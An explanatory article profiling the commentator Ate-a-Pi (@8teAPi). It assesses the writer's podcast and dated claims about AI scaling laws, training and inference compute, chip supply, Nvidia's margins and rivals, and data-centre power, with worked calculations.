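# Ate-a-Pi (@8teAPi) on AI scaling, compute, chips and Nvidia

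## The account and the record it has left

Ate-a-Pi is the pen name of the writer behind @8teAPi, an account on X (formerly Twitter) that comments on artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. In 2024 and 2025 the writer also hosted an interview podcast, *Emergent Behavior*. Commentators of this kind follow the AI industry daily and often argue about how much computing power better models need, who can make the chips, and how long anyone will keep paying for them. Companies train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Forecasting AI therefore often involves forecasting factory output, electricity supply and spending.

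The pen name is the handle read aloud, with "8te" pronounced "ate". Turpentine's own feed for its podcast *Emergent Behavior* identifies the host only as @8teAPi, or "Ate" for short, and some episode notes use "@Ate-A-Pi". Anyone looking for old material has to try all of these spellings.

Nobody seems to have documented when Ate-a-Pi began to write about AI. The earliest dated trace concerns physics. In July 2023 researchers in South Korea announced LK-99, a material they said conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature, and the claim drew wide attention on X. *LK-99 / Room-Temperature Superconductor* (2023), an entry on the internet-culture site Know Your Meme, includes a post of 31 July in which Ate-a-Pi summed up events so far and paid particular attention to Iris, a soil scientist who was trying to make the material in a home kitchen. Ate-a-Pi also followed the quarrels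 within the Korean team. Laboratories that later tried to reproduce the result found no superconductivity. By March 2024, when the podcast started, AI had become the declared subject.

### The podcast

Turpentine, a podcast network, produced *Emergent Behavior* and described it as a show for questions "that we don't actually know the answers to". The show's directory page on Play Podcasts lists 18 episodes and gives its frequency as monthly, which is true only as an average. Sixteen episodes came out between 8 March and 3 July 2024, about one every eight days. The other two came out within a week in October 2025, after a gap of fifteen months. The episodes total about 22 hours.

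Most of the guests were founders explaining their products. Alan Cowen of Hume AI talked about models that detect emotion in voices and faces, Pratik Desai of Kissan about a voice assistant for Indian farmers, and Cecilia Ziniti of GC AI about software for company lawyers. Other episodes covered memes, lucid dreaming, video-game characters and a Dutch YouTuber who had built an AI version of himself. A few guests came from outside start-ups, including Justin Junyang Lin of Alibaba's Qwen models and the astronomer Jason Wright, who discussed Dyson spheres. These episodes suggest that the show was mainly about what people were building with AI, and that the hardware it runs on came up much less.

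One episode, the first, is about chips. On 8 March 2024 Ate-a-Pi interviewed Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Judging by the chapter times on Play Podcasts, they spent about an hour of the 83 minutes on semiconductors and the cost of computing. The chapter headings include the cost of training GPT models, competition in AI hardware, Nvidia's strategy for staying ahead and "the need for timely purchases in AI". These headings only name topics. The last, for example, could refer to advice from Patel, a worry of Ate-a-Pi's or a disagreement between them, and it isn't possible to tell which without the recording.

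Show notes are poor evidence in other ways too. Turpentine's notes for the October 2025 episode with Michal Kovařík, creator of the factory-building game *Factorio*, give the X handle of an earlier guest, Steve Ruiz, instead of Kovařík's, evidently because someone reused an old template. The feed also points to a website for the show, though it is unclear whether a newsletter ever ran there.

### What remains of the writing

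Most of Ate-a-Pi's output consisted of posts and threads on X, which are hard to recover. Only logged-in users can search X, and services that copy threads onto ordinary web pages generally save only those that a reader has asked them to save. A search for the handle alone turns up little. Pairing the name with an event works better, though the results are often other writers' accounts of the posts.

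The fullest of these is in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg* (2024). Mowshowitz writes long surveys of AI news, which also appear on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. In April 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 3, a family of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. On the same day Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Ate-a-Pi posted a write-up of the interview and an explanation of why Meta was giving the model away, and Mowshowitz argued with both at several points.

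Ate-a-Pi's write-up picked out the passages that mattered, and Mowshowitz thought the choice was excellent, especially on the point that Zuckerberg never expects the AI itself to be the product. Zuckerberg had said that Meta does not open-source its own products, and Ate-a-Pi inferred that Meta did not intend Llama 3 to be one, even in the version with some 400 billion parameters that was still to come. A company that does not sell its model has to recover the cost of training in some other way. Mowshowitz suggested that the large model could help to train its successor, hurt competitors such as Google and attract recruits.

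The rest was conjecture about motives and effects. Ate-a-Pi speculated that Zuckerberg could be realistic about AI because Meta had no need to raise capital, while rival companies had to excite investors. This matters for interpreting predictions about scaling, since many come from people who are raising money. Mowshowitz accepted that the incentive "matters on the margin" but thought that the disagreement over AI's future was largely sincere on both sides. He thought that people who expected big jumps believed their own predictions, though they might turn out to be wrong.

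The two disagreed more sharply about the business case. Ate-a-Pi argued that Meta's biggest threat was Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented personalities, and that a free model would undercut it. Mowshowitz replied that a free model might just as easily improve Character.AI's product.

All of this is second-hand. Mowshowitz's comments show how an attentive and critical reader understood Ate-a-Pi, but a paraphrase can easily lose a qualification. They also show that by the spring of 2024 at least one widely read writer on AI was paying attention to Ate-a-Pi, more for interpretation than for news.

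### The terms of the argument

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the computation used. To find one, researchers train a series of models of different sizes, measure how badly each predicts text that it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited size and data, and the other constants come from the fit. In published fits of this form, the exponents a and b are near 0.3. At that value, multiplying the number of parameters by ten roughly halves the term A/N^a and leaves the other two terms unchanged. The error falls in a regular way, but each further reduction of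 the same size takes a larger increase in parameters or data.

The formula gives a model's error in predicting text, but not a date, a profit or a list of tasks the model will be able to do. Someone who writes that scaling will continue may mean that the curve will hold, that companies will find the chips and money to move along it, or that lower error will keep leading to useful abilities. Any one of these could fail while the others held.

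Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For text models it is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The larger of the two Llama 3 models that Meta released in April 2024 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mowshowitz treats such figures as "potential strength rather than strength", because many companies have spent heavily on computation and got a mediocre model.

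Inference compute is the computation used each time a trained model runs, including for long reasoning and teams of agents. The usual approximation is 2 × N operations for every token the model reads or writes, where N is its number of parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, and one with 400 billion needs about 800 billion. The total depends on how many people use the model and how much text it produces. A company could stop training larger models and still need more chips every year, so a slowdown in training would not by itself refute a forecast of rising hardware demand.

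That hardware consists largely of GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips, mostly from Nvidia, on which companies train and run many AI models. A GPU performs thousands of calculations at once, but it is useful only if data reaches it fast enough. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the hardware has to read through them repeatedly as the model generates text. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, supplies this data quickly. TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") packaging process joins HBM and processor dies, the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, into one unit.

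An AI chip of this design needs dies, memory and packaging, and a shortage of any one of them holds up production. A post about a "GPU shortage" might therefore be a claim about TSMC's packaging capacity or about memory supply, and each claim would need different evidence to support it.

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. Listed companies publish it every quarter, which makes it easier to check than most quantities in this field. It is an imperfect measure of available computing power because a company may pay for a building or a power line long before the machines that use it start running.

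### Judging a claim

Testing a forecast requires a dated statement, an outcome that the statement implied, and a verdict. The date has to come from the original post, a recording, or a writer who quoted it at the time, because hindsight may influence later recollections. The tester should work out the implied outcome from the original wording before looking up what happened. If a post predicts that demand for GPUs will stay high through the next year, the test is demand in that year, regardless of Nvidia's share price. There are four possible verdicts.

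- Right: the outcome came about, and within the stated time if there was one.
- Partly right: the direction was correct but the size or the timing was well off, or one half of a double claim held and the other half failed.
- Wrong: the time ran out, or the opposite happened.
- Not yet testable: the deadline lies ahead, or nobody has published the figures that would decide the matter.

In the Llama 3 write-up, from April 2024, Ate-a-Pi argued that an open release would allow "social debugging" outside Meta and so make its platforms easier to moderate. Mowshowitz called this insane, arguing that better AI in everybody's hands makes moderation vastly harder. Ate-a-Pi's claim implies that Meta should find it easier to keep unwanted material off its sites, but it gives no deadline or measure. In January 2025 Meta also loosened its content rules and announced the end of its American fact-checking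 programme, so a later change in its moderation workload would be hard to trace to Llama. The claim is therefore best classed as "not yet testable", despite Mowshowitz's confidence that it was wrong.

Ate-a-Pi's forecasts also need to be separated from summaries of what other people think. The LK-99 post summarized events, so the material's failure does not count against Ate-a-Pi unless the account predicted somewhere that it would work. Zuckerberg expected limits on energy supply to slow the growth of AI before long. Ate-a-Pi shares that forecast only if a post endorses it or bases a further prediction on it. The same rule applies to interview questions, since a host may put a view to a guest just to hear the answer.

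Even careful verdicts on the forecasts in this record would not give a success rate, because other writers tend to quote the striking posts, and a forecast that drew no reaction in 2024 may have left no trace outside X. In the spring of 2024 very many people expected Nvidia to sell more chips the following year, so a correct forecast of that is only weak evidence of good judgement. A correct forecast that named the bottleneck, or the quarter in which it would ease, would be much stronger evidence.

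## How far scaling will go

Ate-a-Pi's clearest dated remarks about scaling come from June 2024, in response to *Situational Awareness*, a newly published 165-page essay on where AI was heading by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that AI's abilities had risen steadily as companies used more training compute and better methods, and that the same trends could plausibly produce "drop-in remote workers" by 2027. In his forecast, some of these would do AI research, speeding up progress and leading to superintelligence within a few years. Getting there would take a computing cluster costing $100 billion, and perhaps one costing $1 trillion.

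Mowshowitz's *The Leopold Model* (2024), a long survey of the essay and reactions to it, quotes one post by Ate-a-Pi and sums up a thread in one sentence. According to Mowshowitz, Ate-a-Pi "doubts the scaling parts but considers plausible", and thinks that cost will slow things down, that not everyone wants the technology and that China is only 15 months behind. Ate-a-Pi also guessed that China would not dare to try very hard to steal American secrets, and might clamp down on AI to protect Communist Party rule instead of racing. Apart from the 15 months, Mowshowitz gives no numbers or dates for these views, and does not say whether Ate-a-Pi doubted the spending, the error curve or the step from lower error to useful abilities.

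### The size of a training run

Wolfe explains in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a scaling law lets a company predict the result of a large training run before paying for it. The cost follows from the training compute, C, which is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations.

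In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The Llama 3 model of the same size took nearly eleven times as much, because Meta used about 15 trillion tokens.

The hardware gives another way to estimate C. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and keeps them 40% utilised for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The total is

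100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than 500 times Chinchilla's figure. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and computing on LessWrong, estimated that the largest models trained in 2024 were about this size. Meta's run was much smaller. According to *Llama 3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, Meta used at most 16,000 GPUs at once. At the same speed and utilisation, they would have finished training the 70-billion-parameter model in about 11 days.

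A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest error. At that ratio, 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough to train a model of about 1.6 trillion parameters on 32 trillion tokens. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run.

Ate-a-Pi's podcast covered this choice on 12 June 2024, with Justin Junyang Lin of Alibaba's Qwen project as guest and Eugene Cheah of Recursal.AI as guest host. Turpentine's chapter list includes "Model Sizing and Computational Constraints" and a later discussion of how model size affects the handling of dialects and mixed-language speech. These were questions for a model builder and don't amount to a forecast by Ate-a-Pi.

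DeepMind's published constants for the error formula, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, show how slowly error falls. They are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Multiplying both parameters and data by ten takes 100 times the compute and gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The part of the error that scaling can remove has halved, but the total has fallen by only about 6%. Other researchers later revised the constants, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why cost is a serious objection to any forecast that depends on scaling alone.

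### From lower error to new abilities

A drop in L from 1.94 to 1.81 is not enough to tell whether a model can do an accountant's job. L is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens are easy to predict or unrelated to any given skill. If one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, a model could go from hopeless to reliable at arithmetic with hardly any change in L.

Long tasks add another difficulty because the scaling formula does not give a model's success rate per step, and a small, smooth improvement in that rate produces a large jump in the share of tasks finished. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61%.

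Researchers have predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over a set of tasks from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. Predicting one particular ability is harder, especially when the model has to write out an answer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, note that such tests have been studied much less than multiple-choice ones. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* adds that it is unclear how even successfully extrapolated trends translate into different behaviour. Getting error to fall as models scale also takes skill. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, objects to the common view that scaling laws are almost trivial, drawing on experience of training models.

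Much of the criticism of Aschenbrenner concerned this step. His graph had compute on one axis and human equivalents, such as "smart high schooler" for GPT-4, on the other. Mowshowitz gave an 85% chance that the trends in compute and error would hold for a while, but only about a 50% chance that they would translate into abilities roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. The technology executive Emmett Shear accepted the trend line but complained that the human labels were "assuming the conclusion".

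Ate-a-Pi made a similar complaint, calling these measures of intelligence "so so muddy", and proposed two replacements. The first was the point at which an AI matches the Medallion Fund, the hedge fund with the best record. Ate-a-Pi put the fund's returns at 62% a year over 30 years, against a long-term market return of 10%. The second was the point at which an AI allocates the world's resources more efficiently than the market economy. Both would measure what an AI achieves as conditions change and compare that with the combined intelligence of many people instead of one person's IQ.

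Both tests have serious practical problems. A dollar growing at 62% a year for 30 years becomes about $1.9 million, against $17 at 10%. No investor can earn such returns on large sums, because big trades move prices, and Medallion's managers limit its size for that reason. A full comparison would also take 30 years. Medallion already trades by computer using statistical models, so it is an odd choice to represent human judgement. Economists have no agreed measure of how efficiently a whole economy allocates resources. Ate-a-Pi proposed the tests as ways to measure progress and gave neither a date, so there is no forecast to judge.

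### Money and text

The case that cost will slow scaling has a more exact version, which Nesov set out in 2025. It starts from estimates of the largest training systems:

| Year | Chips | Cost of the system | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | not given | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 (planned) | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
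| 2028 (projected) | not given | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

On these figures, the computing power of the largest system multiplies by about 3.55 each year. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.4, and higher spending accounts for the rest. If the trend continued, a system in 2030 would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more valuable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. A hundredfold increase, enough to halve the removable error in the earlier example, takes less than four years at the recent rate and nearly fourteen at 1.4. Nesov calculated that repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would take until about 2050.

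Text would run short at around the same time. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. They need less compute for a given quality but more data, perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter in the sparsest designs. By that estimate, the 2026 system could use 400 trillion tokens and the 2028 system 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. Developers can repeat a text about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit. Repetition might therefore provide nearly enough data for the 2026 system, but not for the 2028 one.

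Readers on LessWrong challenged several of these steps. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink in a slowdown, making computing cheaper. Nesov replied that even removing the margins entirely would save less than three years. Another estimate, based on growth in chip production and in performance per chip, came to about 1.56 times a year, and Nesov accepted 2045 as a possible date in place of 2050. A more pessimistic objection was that chip designers pay for research out of sales, so hardware might stop improving if sales stopped growing.

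One reader suspected that very large training datasets already repeat the same ideas in different words, so further repetition would help less than the smaller experiments indicated. Another answered that text contains an enormous number of rare facts, and that more text gives a model more chances to learn them. Models might also write their own training material in mathematics and programming, where software can reject mistakes.

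I find it significant that Nesov did not particularly expect this slowdown.

The argument held only if AI did not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029 and newer training methods did not produce new abilities.

Ate-a-Pi raised a far more distant limit in an episode of 22 October 2025 called "Dyson Spheres by 2040?" A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical swarm of structures that captures most of a star's energy. The guest, the Penn State astronomer Jason Wright, explained why building one within even 50 years is physically impossible. The topics listed in Turpentine's notes include the mass required, the possible dismantling of Jupiter, the lack of self-replicating machines and the problem of cooling computers in space.

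### Spending compute on answers

In late 2024 the debate shifted from training compute to inference compute. Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, described a new dominant narrative that no laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4, so progress would now come from letting models "think" for longer before answering. Ate-a-Pi's June thread predates this dispute, so it is not evidence of which side the account took.

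Developers train reasoning models partly by giving them problems whose answers a program can check and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Nesov doubted that this created new abilities. In one set of experiments, models with reasoning training beat the original models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. The training seemed mainly to help a model find sooner the answers it could already find by luck. A reader countered that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs, kept improving up to 8,192 attempts. Nesov wanted to see how its original model would do with as many attempts.

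Teams of agents can multiply the number of attempts. Suppose 10,000 agents work on one mathematical problem for 100 hours, each writing 50 tokens a second with a model that uses a trillion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, they would use about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the 100,000-GPU training run above. Extra attempts are usually of little use when nobody can tell which one is correct, but a proof checker can identify a correct proof. A company could therefore run very large searches without training a larger model, at least in fields where a computer can check the work. How much those searches found would still depend on the model.

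### The claims against the record

In April 2024 Ate-a-Pi speculated that Zuckerberg was being realistic about AI while companies that needed capital were exaggerating. The commentator Daniel Jeffries proposed GPT-5 as the test of who was right. Mowshowitz warned in *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg* that a middling result would settle little, especially if OpenAI released smaller improvements first. OpenAI did release several intermediate models before GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. But Ate-a-Pi's claim was about motives, so it can't be tested on this evidence.

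Ate-a-Pi's June 2024 view of scaling, that it was doubtful but plausible, cannot yet be tested against Aschenbrenner's date, since 2027 has not begun. Events so far have supported the plausibility more than the doubt. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found the essay's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. But Ate-a-Pi's view deserves little credit, because it would have fit almost any outcome.

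Ate-a-Pi was right that not everyone wants the technology, though this was already true in 2024. Whether that reluctance matters for scaling depends on who pays. Mowshowitz argued that slow adoption elsewhere would hardly delay progress if the AI laboratories used the new systems. But if Nesov is right, the laboratories eventually need customers to pay for larger training runs.

Revenue figures give some support to the claim that cost will slow scaling. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a review that used Anthropic's Claude to check the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay, counts revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner predicted an annual revenue rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. The claim about cost cannot be tested yet because Mowshowitz's summary gives no deadline, but Nesov's estimates suggest that the real test will come from 2028 to 2030.

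The remark about China described the position in June 2024, 15 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so it in effect put the best Chinese models level with the original GPT-4. The gap soon looked smaller, at least for reasoning models, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. That comparison doesn't show whether the 15-month estimate was accurate at the time, and Ate-a-Pi is not known to have predicted how the gap would change.

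## Chips, Nvidia and data centres

Ate-a-Pi spoke most fully about hardware in August 2026 on *AI in the AM*, a live morning show. Ate-a-Pi hosts it with Nathan Labenz under the name Prakash Narayanan. The show's website, AI:AM, links Narayanan to the account @8teapi and says Narayanan studied electrical engineering at Stanford and worked in investment banking and distressed debt before turning to AI. The remarks on chips are mostly about prices and profit margins.

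No comments by Ate-a-Pi seem to survive outside X about Sam Altman's reported plan to fund chip factories (February 2024), the fall in share prices linked to DeepSeek (January 2025) or the launch of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre venture (January 2025).

### From wafer to working cluster

Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Nvidia's chief executive in *Jensen Huang* (2026), said that Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, which makes the processor dies and packages them with HBM, and that another Taiwanese manufacturer assembles the racks.

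TSMC prints copies of the design on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. A large AI die covers about 800 square millimetres, close to the maximum a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so a wafer holds just over 60. If a GPU uses two such dies, 500,000 GPUs need about 16,000 wafers, or 20,000 if a fifth of the dies are faulty. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described a shortage of wafers from N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes. Chiam, Xie and Wang write for SemiAnalysis, the firm run by Dylan Patel, Ate-a-Pi's first podcast guest.

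SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's Blackwell B200 GPU has up to 192 gigabytes of it, so half a million GPUs need up to 96 million gigabytes. Micron has said HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so AI orders leave less memory for phones and computers. SemiAnalysis listed memory among the constraints in March.

In the CoWoS process, TSMC places the dies and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base. This packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023. That September TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet only about 80% of demand for it and expected the shortage to last a year and a half, until around March 2025. The forecast was wrong, although TSMC had the best view of the orders. The company greatly expanded its packaging lines, but orders grew faster,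 and in January 2026 the hosts of The Circuit, a podcast about the semiconductor business, were still discussing CoWoS as a bottleneck. By 2026 wafers and memory were short as well.

The finished racks then need a site with power. Assume that each GPU accounts for 2 kW, including its share of cooling and networking. A site with 1 GW, or a million kilowatts, can then hold

1,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 500,000 GPUs

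Running all year, the site would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $440 million, far less than the machines. An operator can therefore afford to pay well above the usual rate, but getting enough electricity where and when it is needed is harder.

Specialists disagree about how hard that is. Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* describes a 2026 event with engineers from Nvidia and Google where the audience overwhelmingly named energy as the biggest bottleneck, and the speakers largely agreed. Judging by the chapter titles of an interview from the same year, Dylan Patel thinks power in the United States "will not be a problem" and the main constraint by 2030 will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Both views could be right at different times. A company that needs power quickly can install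 gas turbines, if it can get them, but ASML makes only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year.

Deployment also takes a long time. Nesov notes in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that Nvidia's GB200 racks came out in 2024, but gigawatt-scale systems using them weren't built until 2026. So even if TSMC cleared its backlog, customers might not notice for a year or more.

Ate-a-Pi's one clear remark about such delays came on 18 August 2026. Jonathan Cornelissen of the training company DataCamp wanted to replace an expensive AI model with a cheaper one whose weights anyone can download. A vendor asked for a commitment of more than $10 million and offered to have the service running in the second quarter of 2027. Cornelissen thought the vendors were short of GPUs. Ate-a-Pi observed that the market expects such models to dominate, "but then it takes nine months to deploy". This describes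 the offer accurately, but a single vendor's quote is weak evidence about the market.

### Sand and intellectual property

Two days later Ate-a-Pi said that buyers of a data centre costing $50 billion per gigawatt are paying for "sand and intellectual property", according to the transcript that accompanies The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026). The materials would fetch a few cents on the dollar as scrap. Most of the price is gross margins, which accumulate as each company sells to the next. A gross margin is the share of a company's sales left after the direct cost of what it sells. Ate-a-Pi put gross margins at 70–80% for AI laboratories, 30–40% for cloud companies, about 70% for Nvidia, 80–90% for memory makers and about 50% for both TSMC and ASML.

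A company with a gross margin m has direct costs of (1 − m) for each dollar of sales. If those costs went entirely to the next company in the chain, $100 paid to a laboratory would shrink as follows by the time it had passed through the cloud company, Nvidia and TSMC:

$100 × 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ $2.40

The real chain is less extreme, because a cloud company also pays for buildings and electricity, and Nvidia buys memory as well as dies. But the outline and most of the figures are right. Nvidia's gross margin was above 70% in each of its last two full financial years. TSMC's was nearly 60% in 2025, so Ate-a-Pi's figure was too low.

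Ate-a-Pi argues, less convincingly, that the high margins are the incentive needed to get some of the smartest people in the world to work on these problems. In 2023, Micron was selling memory for less than it cost to make, though its engineers were presumably just as capable then. Margins rose because customers needed more memory than the industry could supply. Some of the margin pays for expertise, but some comes from scarcity and would shrink if new factories caught up with demand.

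Ate-a-Pi also admired the supply chain, calling it "this immense economic endeavor of humanity as a whole" and citing copper from Mongolia, energy from Texas and argon from Ukraine. "Argon" was perhaps a slip for neon, the gas that chipmakers have mainly relied on Ukraine for.

### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value, roughly 17%. A week earlier DeepSeek had released R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. That figure was surprisingly low, even though it left out earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

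Pessimists about Nvidia reasoned that if a good model needs far less computing, companies will buy fewer chips. Optimists answered with an argument that the economist William Stanley Jevons made about coal in 1865: more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so people used more coal. The disagreement comes down to how strongly use responds to price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor k and the price of a task falls to 1/k. If use then rises by a factor of k^e, total computing changes by

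k^e ÷ k = k^(e − 1)

With a tenfold improvement, total computing would fall by about two-thirds if the exponent e were 0.5 and roughly triple if it were 1.5. Nobody knew the exponent in January 2025, and it probably differs between uses.

Adam Wenchel of the software company Arthur, a guest on Ate-a-Pi's show, described a customer whose experience supports the optimists' view. A large online retailer had built a customer-service agent that worked well, but offering it to everyone would have cost about $400 million. Fewer than 5% of users got it, presumably for around $20 million or less. The retailer is now moving to Alibaba's Qwen models and expects a full service to cost about $125 million. Total spending would rise at least sixfold, even though the cost per user would fall by more than two-thirds.

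Liu (2025) took a third position in *What crash?*, written two days after the fall, concluding that AI would carry on but that Nvidia's "fat margins" might not. Those margins rested on a near-monopoly in efficient computing with a complete set of hardware and software, but AMD already offered more calculations per dollar.

Nvidia's results support the optimists so far. Its revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the fall. A year later it was $68.1 billion, a record that the newsletter Future of Computing (2026) also noted. Gross margin fell only from 75% to 71% between the two financial years, so Liu's worry had barely begun to come true. In April 2026 Nvidia's own researchers could not get all the GPUs they wanted. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads work on its Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) that Huang sometimes turns down his requests because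 the GPUs are already sold.

This record refutes the prediction of an early collapse in demand. It is weaker evidence for Jevons's argument, because Nvidia's sales also rose for reasons unrelated to cheap models, including larger training runs and reasoning models that use more inference compute. The analyst Peddie also argued in *Supply, the growth limiter, not circular investment* (2026) that supply was the limit. When it is, sales follow factory output, so they don't measure exactly how much customers would have bought.

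### Nvidia's lead and its rivals

Ate-a-Pi has described Nvidia's margin but has made no recorded prediction of how long it will last. Guests on the show have made bolder claims. Jay Dawani of Lemurian Labs attributed Nvidia's lead to kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. Dawani estimated that covering every combination of hardware and workload would take about 106 billion kernels, and that only about 2,000 engineers can write good ones, 90% of them within one company's ecosystem. Lemurian sells software to get round this problem, so it has a reason to make it sound large.

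Bing Xu of INT21 argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026) that using AI to write the kernels will deepen the advantage of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, though it might be expected to help Nvidia's rivals. Dawani's explanation of Nvidia's strength makes this plausible, because the tools Nvidia has built over twenty years give programmers, and presumably AI models, quick feedback on what works. Dylan Patel thinks the advantage was never really about CUDA. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the largest gains come from designing models, software and chips together. For example, DeepSeek designed its model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Google's AI chips, called TPUs, run it poorly.

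Some of the biggest buyers have nevertheless spread their orders. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says in a video for the company's share offering that it trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (transcribed in Willison, 2026). Its 2025 agreement with Google covers about a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt (Gwern, *‘AI hardware’ directory*). Meta has committed up to $100 billion to AMD. Nesov argued that companies wanting to serve models with tens of trillions of parameters in 2026–2028 would need TPUs or something like them, because suitable Nvidia systems would arrive too late. So a company with enough engineers can do without Nvidia, even if Nvidia remains the easiest choice for everyone else.

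Rival chips face the same shortages, because most AI processors depend on TSMC and the leading ones also need HBM. According to another of Dylan Patel's chapter titles, Nvidia secured its TSMC allocation early and Google "is getting squeezed". Part of Nvidia's lead therefore comes from purchasing, and a competitor with a better chip could still be unable to get enough of them made.

Kunle Olukotun, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the chip company SambaNova, made the most technical case against GPUs on the show of 2 July 2026. Olukotun said that training mainly involves multiplying large matrices, which GPUs do well, but inference mainly involves moving data. A system whose memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second could read the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model 57 times a second, and so generate at most 57 tokens a second for one user. Olukotun said that GPUs often achieve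 only 10–20% of what their memory and connections can deliver, while SambaNova aims for 70–80%. In this example, 15% would give about 9 tokens a second, and 75% about 43.

By this account, much of the waste comes from running one kernel at a time. The GPU writes each intermediate result to HBM, and the next kernel fetches it back. SambaNova merges the steps into a single kernel and keeps intermediate results in memory on the chip. The comparison is between a common result for GPUs and a target for SambaNova's own product. Operators can recover some of the loss by serving many users each time the GPU reads the parameters.

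These arguments are Olukotun's, not Ate-a-Pi's, although the automatic transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) labels Olukotun's answers "Prakash". The question of whether Nvidia was trying to "brute force" the problem with more bandwidth could have come from either host, and it contains no forecast.

In June the hosts made a more useful comparison, likening AI laboratories to airlines, which try to earn as much as possible from a fixed fleet. It is unclear from the show notes which host thought of it. Laboratories seem to behave this way when chips are scarce. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026, and Chiam and colleagues thought it would have added more with more computing power.

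### What a gigawatt costs and earns

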